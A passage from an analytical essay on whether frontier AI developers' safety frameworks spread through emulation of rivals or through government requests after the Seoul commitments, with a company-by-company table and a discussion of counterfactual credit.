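Two governments' policies can become more alike without either influencing the other, so Gilardi treats similarity as a possible starting point for research on diffusion but not as its subject. Companies' safety frameworks can also become more alike without one company influencing another, especially since many companies had the same advisers.

The risks that companies chose to cover illustrate the problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows how far the nine later companies match them:

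- Magic, Microsoft and Amazon cover all three.
- Meta, G42, xAI and NVIDIA cover weapons and cyberattacks, but METR does not list automated AI research among their risks.
- Naver covers loss of control and misuse, including for biochemical weapons. Cohere covers malware and other existing harms.

The first group looks most like the leaders, but Microsoft and Amazon could have found the same three risks in METR's comparison. Magic published before that comparison first appeared. The second group's risks match the two on which the Frontier Model Forum found a consensus, though only Meta in that group belonged to the Forum. Both groups are based on the versions METR read in late 2025, some of which the companies had already revised.

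Similar wording is also evidence of how a company wrote its framework, not of why it decided to have one. A company could decide to publish because its rivals had, and then write something completely different. So the similarity of the texts is weak evidence for or against emulation.

### What companies gave as their reasons

Meta's launch post in February 2025 linked its framework to the promise it made at Seoul. G42 credited METR and SaferAI with helping write its framework. The current version of Google's framework cites the UK's guidance as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's first framework came closest to naming a rival's example as a motive, because it credited other organisations that had published Responsible Scaling Policies, but it also described itself as a way to meet the White House commitments.

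OpenAI later published a report that shows why such statements need caution. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, released shortly before the Paris summit, describes the company's progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. The report covers OpenAI's safety framework first, although the company had published that framework five months before the Seoul commitments existed. It mentions Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon only as fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum. Someone who read only this report might wrongly conclude that the Seoul commitments had produced the framework.

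Companies also have reasons to name governments rather than rivals. Citing an official commitment makes a company look cooperative, while praising a competitor's safety policy promotes the competitor. We should therefore expect launch posts to show less evidence of emulation, even if it was common.

Better disclosure could help separate the influence of rivals from that of governments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they would have done anyway. The Seoul text required companies to explain how they were carrying out their promises, but not what they would have done without them.

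### The eleven companies one by one

The table combines the four kinds of evidence. "High" confidence means several kinds support the classification and nothing important counts against it. "Medium" means there is a serious gap or a plausible alternative, and "low" means the evidence is thin or conflicting.

| Developer | Without rivals' frameworks | Without governments' requests | Main cause | Confidence |
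|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Perhaps only an internal policy, or a later one | Probably still published | Emulation | Medium |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear, as it was already developing a similar system in October 2023 | Probably still published, perhaps later | Undecided | Low |
| Magic | Perhaps nothing until it had a frontier model | Probably still published | Emulation | Medium |
| Naver | Probably published | Probably nothing | Brokering | Medium |
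| Meta | Probably published | Probably nothing by December 2025 | Brokering | High |
| G42 | Probably published, with its advisers' help | Probably nothing | Brokering | High |
| Cohere | Probably published much the same text | Probably nothing | Brokering | High |
| Microsoft | Published later, or with a different design | Probably continued to rely on OpenAI's framework | Both | Medium |
| Amazon | Probably published, with a different design | Probably nothing by December 2025 | Brokering | Medium |
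| xAI | Probably published | Perhaps published later | Brokering | Medium |
| NVIDIA | Probably published | Unclear | Brokering | Low |

The second column is based on the questionable assumption, discussed below, that governments would still have made the Seoul request even if rivals had published nothing.

The table lists brokering as the main cause for seven companies, emulation for two and both for one, and leaves the cause undecided for Google DeepMind. Only three of these judgements deserve high confidence, all for brokering.

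Meta had read its rivals' frameworks for more than a year without publishing its own, and when it did publish one, its launch post cited the Seoul promise. Cohere openly disagreed with the leading companies about which risks mattered, so it had little reason to want a framework like theirs. G42 seemed to want the status of a leading AI company, but the group it was "proud to join" was the list of signatories, which would not have existed without the two governments.

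The credit is less certain for Amazon and xAI because they compete more directly with the early adopters, and their customers and staff could have started to ask for a framework at any time in 2025. xAI also published its draft ten days after the summit opened, so the deadline roughly explains the timing but was not strict enough to make xAI meet it. Naver's case is uncertain mainly because its framework's publication date is uncertain.

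NVIDIA joined the commitments three days before the deadline and had a framework by the end of March. It may have signed because a framework was nearly ready, in which case signing did not cause it to write one. Competition with the leading developers is an even weaker explanation than the commitments, because NVIDIA had no frontier models in development when it later revised the framework.

Magic is the clearest example of a company that published a safety framework without having promised to, so a promise of its own can't have been the cause. The attention that frameworks received after Seoul could still have influenced it. Magic might also have taken the idea directly from METR.

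### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

The table can be turned into percentages, with governments responsible for perhaps 70% of the adoptions and rivals for the rest, only if each framework had a single cause. Suppose that a company will publish a framework only if it has both a worked example to follow and a deadline to meet, and that a rival supplies the example and a government sets the deadline. The company would not publish without the rival, because it would have nothing to build on, or without the government, because it would put the work off indefinitely. Each was necessary, so each deserves 100% of the credit, and the shares add up to 200%.

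Four outcomes are possible for a company that had both a rival's example and a government's request:

| Would publish with only the rival's example | Would publish with only the government's request | What was necessary | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both | 200% |
| Yes | No | The rival's example | 100% |
| No | Yes | The government's request | 100% |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0% |

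In the last case, either influence might have been enough alone, or the company might have published without any prompting. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither gets credit under this test, although one may well have prompted the company in practice. Splitting the credit equally would make the totals add up to 100%, but it would not help predict what happens if governments stop asking. In the first case, for example, giving governments half the credit would wrongly imply that half the framework would survive without them.

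Beckert describes a historical case in which several causes combined. In the late nineteenth century, Japan modelled its army, police and civil law on those of several European states. Foreign powers would recognise Japan as a sovereign state only if it reformed, but Japanese reformers also wanted to industrialise and build a modern state. Outside pressure gave Japan a reason to change, and copying European models saved it some of the work of designing new institutions.

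Microsoft may be a similar case. It could have copied OpenAI's framework as early as December 2023 but published nothing of its own for more than a year, so the example alone was not enough. After signing at Seoul, it published a framework around the deadline, using OpenAI's four risk levels. We can't tell whether the deadline would have been enough without the example, because Microsoft already had the example when it signed. It could certainly have written some kind of policy from the UK's guidance.

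Rivals may also have influenced companies indirectly, through governments. If Anthropic had published nothing in September 2023, the UK's guidance would probably have looked different, and the Seoul text drew on that guidance. Governments might then have asked for something less specific than a framework, or asked later. The table shows the case where rivals' frameworks are removed but the Seoul request stays in place, and there rivals get little credit for Cohere or G42. They might get full credit for both if Anthropic's framework were removed at the start and everything that followed could change too.

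The second version of the question is much harder to answer, because METR was already promoting the same idea and advisers such as Paul Christiano had access to the British government. Officials could have learned of the idea without Anthropic, but they would have had to ask companies for a kind of document that no company had yet produced.

### The best case for each side

People who credit rivals with the spread can argue that governments formalised an existing practice. Companies could agree to the commitments because leading developers had already shown that they could publish a framework and keep releasing models. On this view, the deadline only sped up the publication of frameworks that companies would have produced anyway because of competition.

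But most companies had more than a year to follow the leaders' examples and didn't. Apart from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and possibly Naver, none published a framework before February 2025. The frameworks also stopped spreading after the deadline, with METR recording no new adopters between March and December. If competition had been about to produce them anyway, some of the remaining signatories and non-signatories should have followed later in 2025, when they had twelve examples to copy and many more customers.

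Competition can also discourage adoption. Shipan and Volden expected cities to hold off on restricting smoking if customers could go to a nearby city without the rule. An AI developer has a similar reason to delay if a framework might slow its releases while its rivals have none. A common deadline reduces this worry because many companies accept it together.

The case for crediting governments rests mainly on that deadline. It led Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to produce frameworks, which the UK's looser request in 2023 had not done. G42 and Cohere, two of the high-confidence cases, also had little reason to match Anthropic's framework.

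However, six of the thirteen companies that owed a framework did not have one on METR's list by December 2025, so a request and a date were not enough by themselves. The seven that did publish may have been those that found it easiest or had already planned to. By early 2025 they also had more capable models, better templates and European rules to prepare for. Some of them might have published during 2025 without the Seoul promise, and the rough calculation above allows for several such cases.

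The evidence that governments determined when most companies published is therefore stronger than the evidence of how many would never have published without government involvement. Anthropic's influence is easy to see in what companies and governments wrote, but there is little direct evidence that it led any company except OpenAI, and perhaps Magic, to decide to publish.
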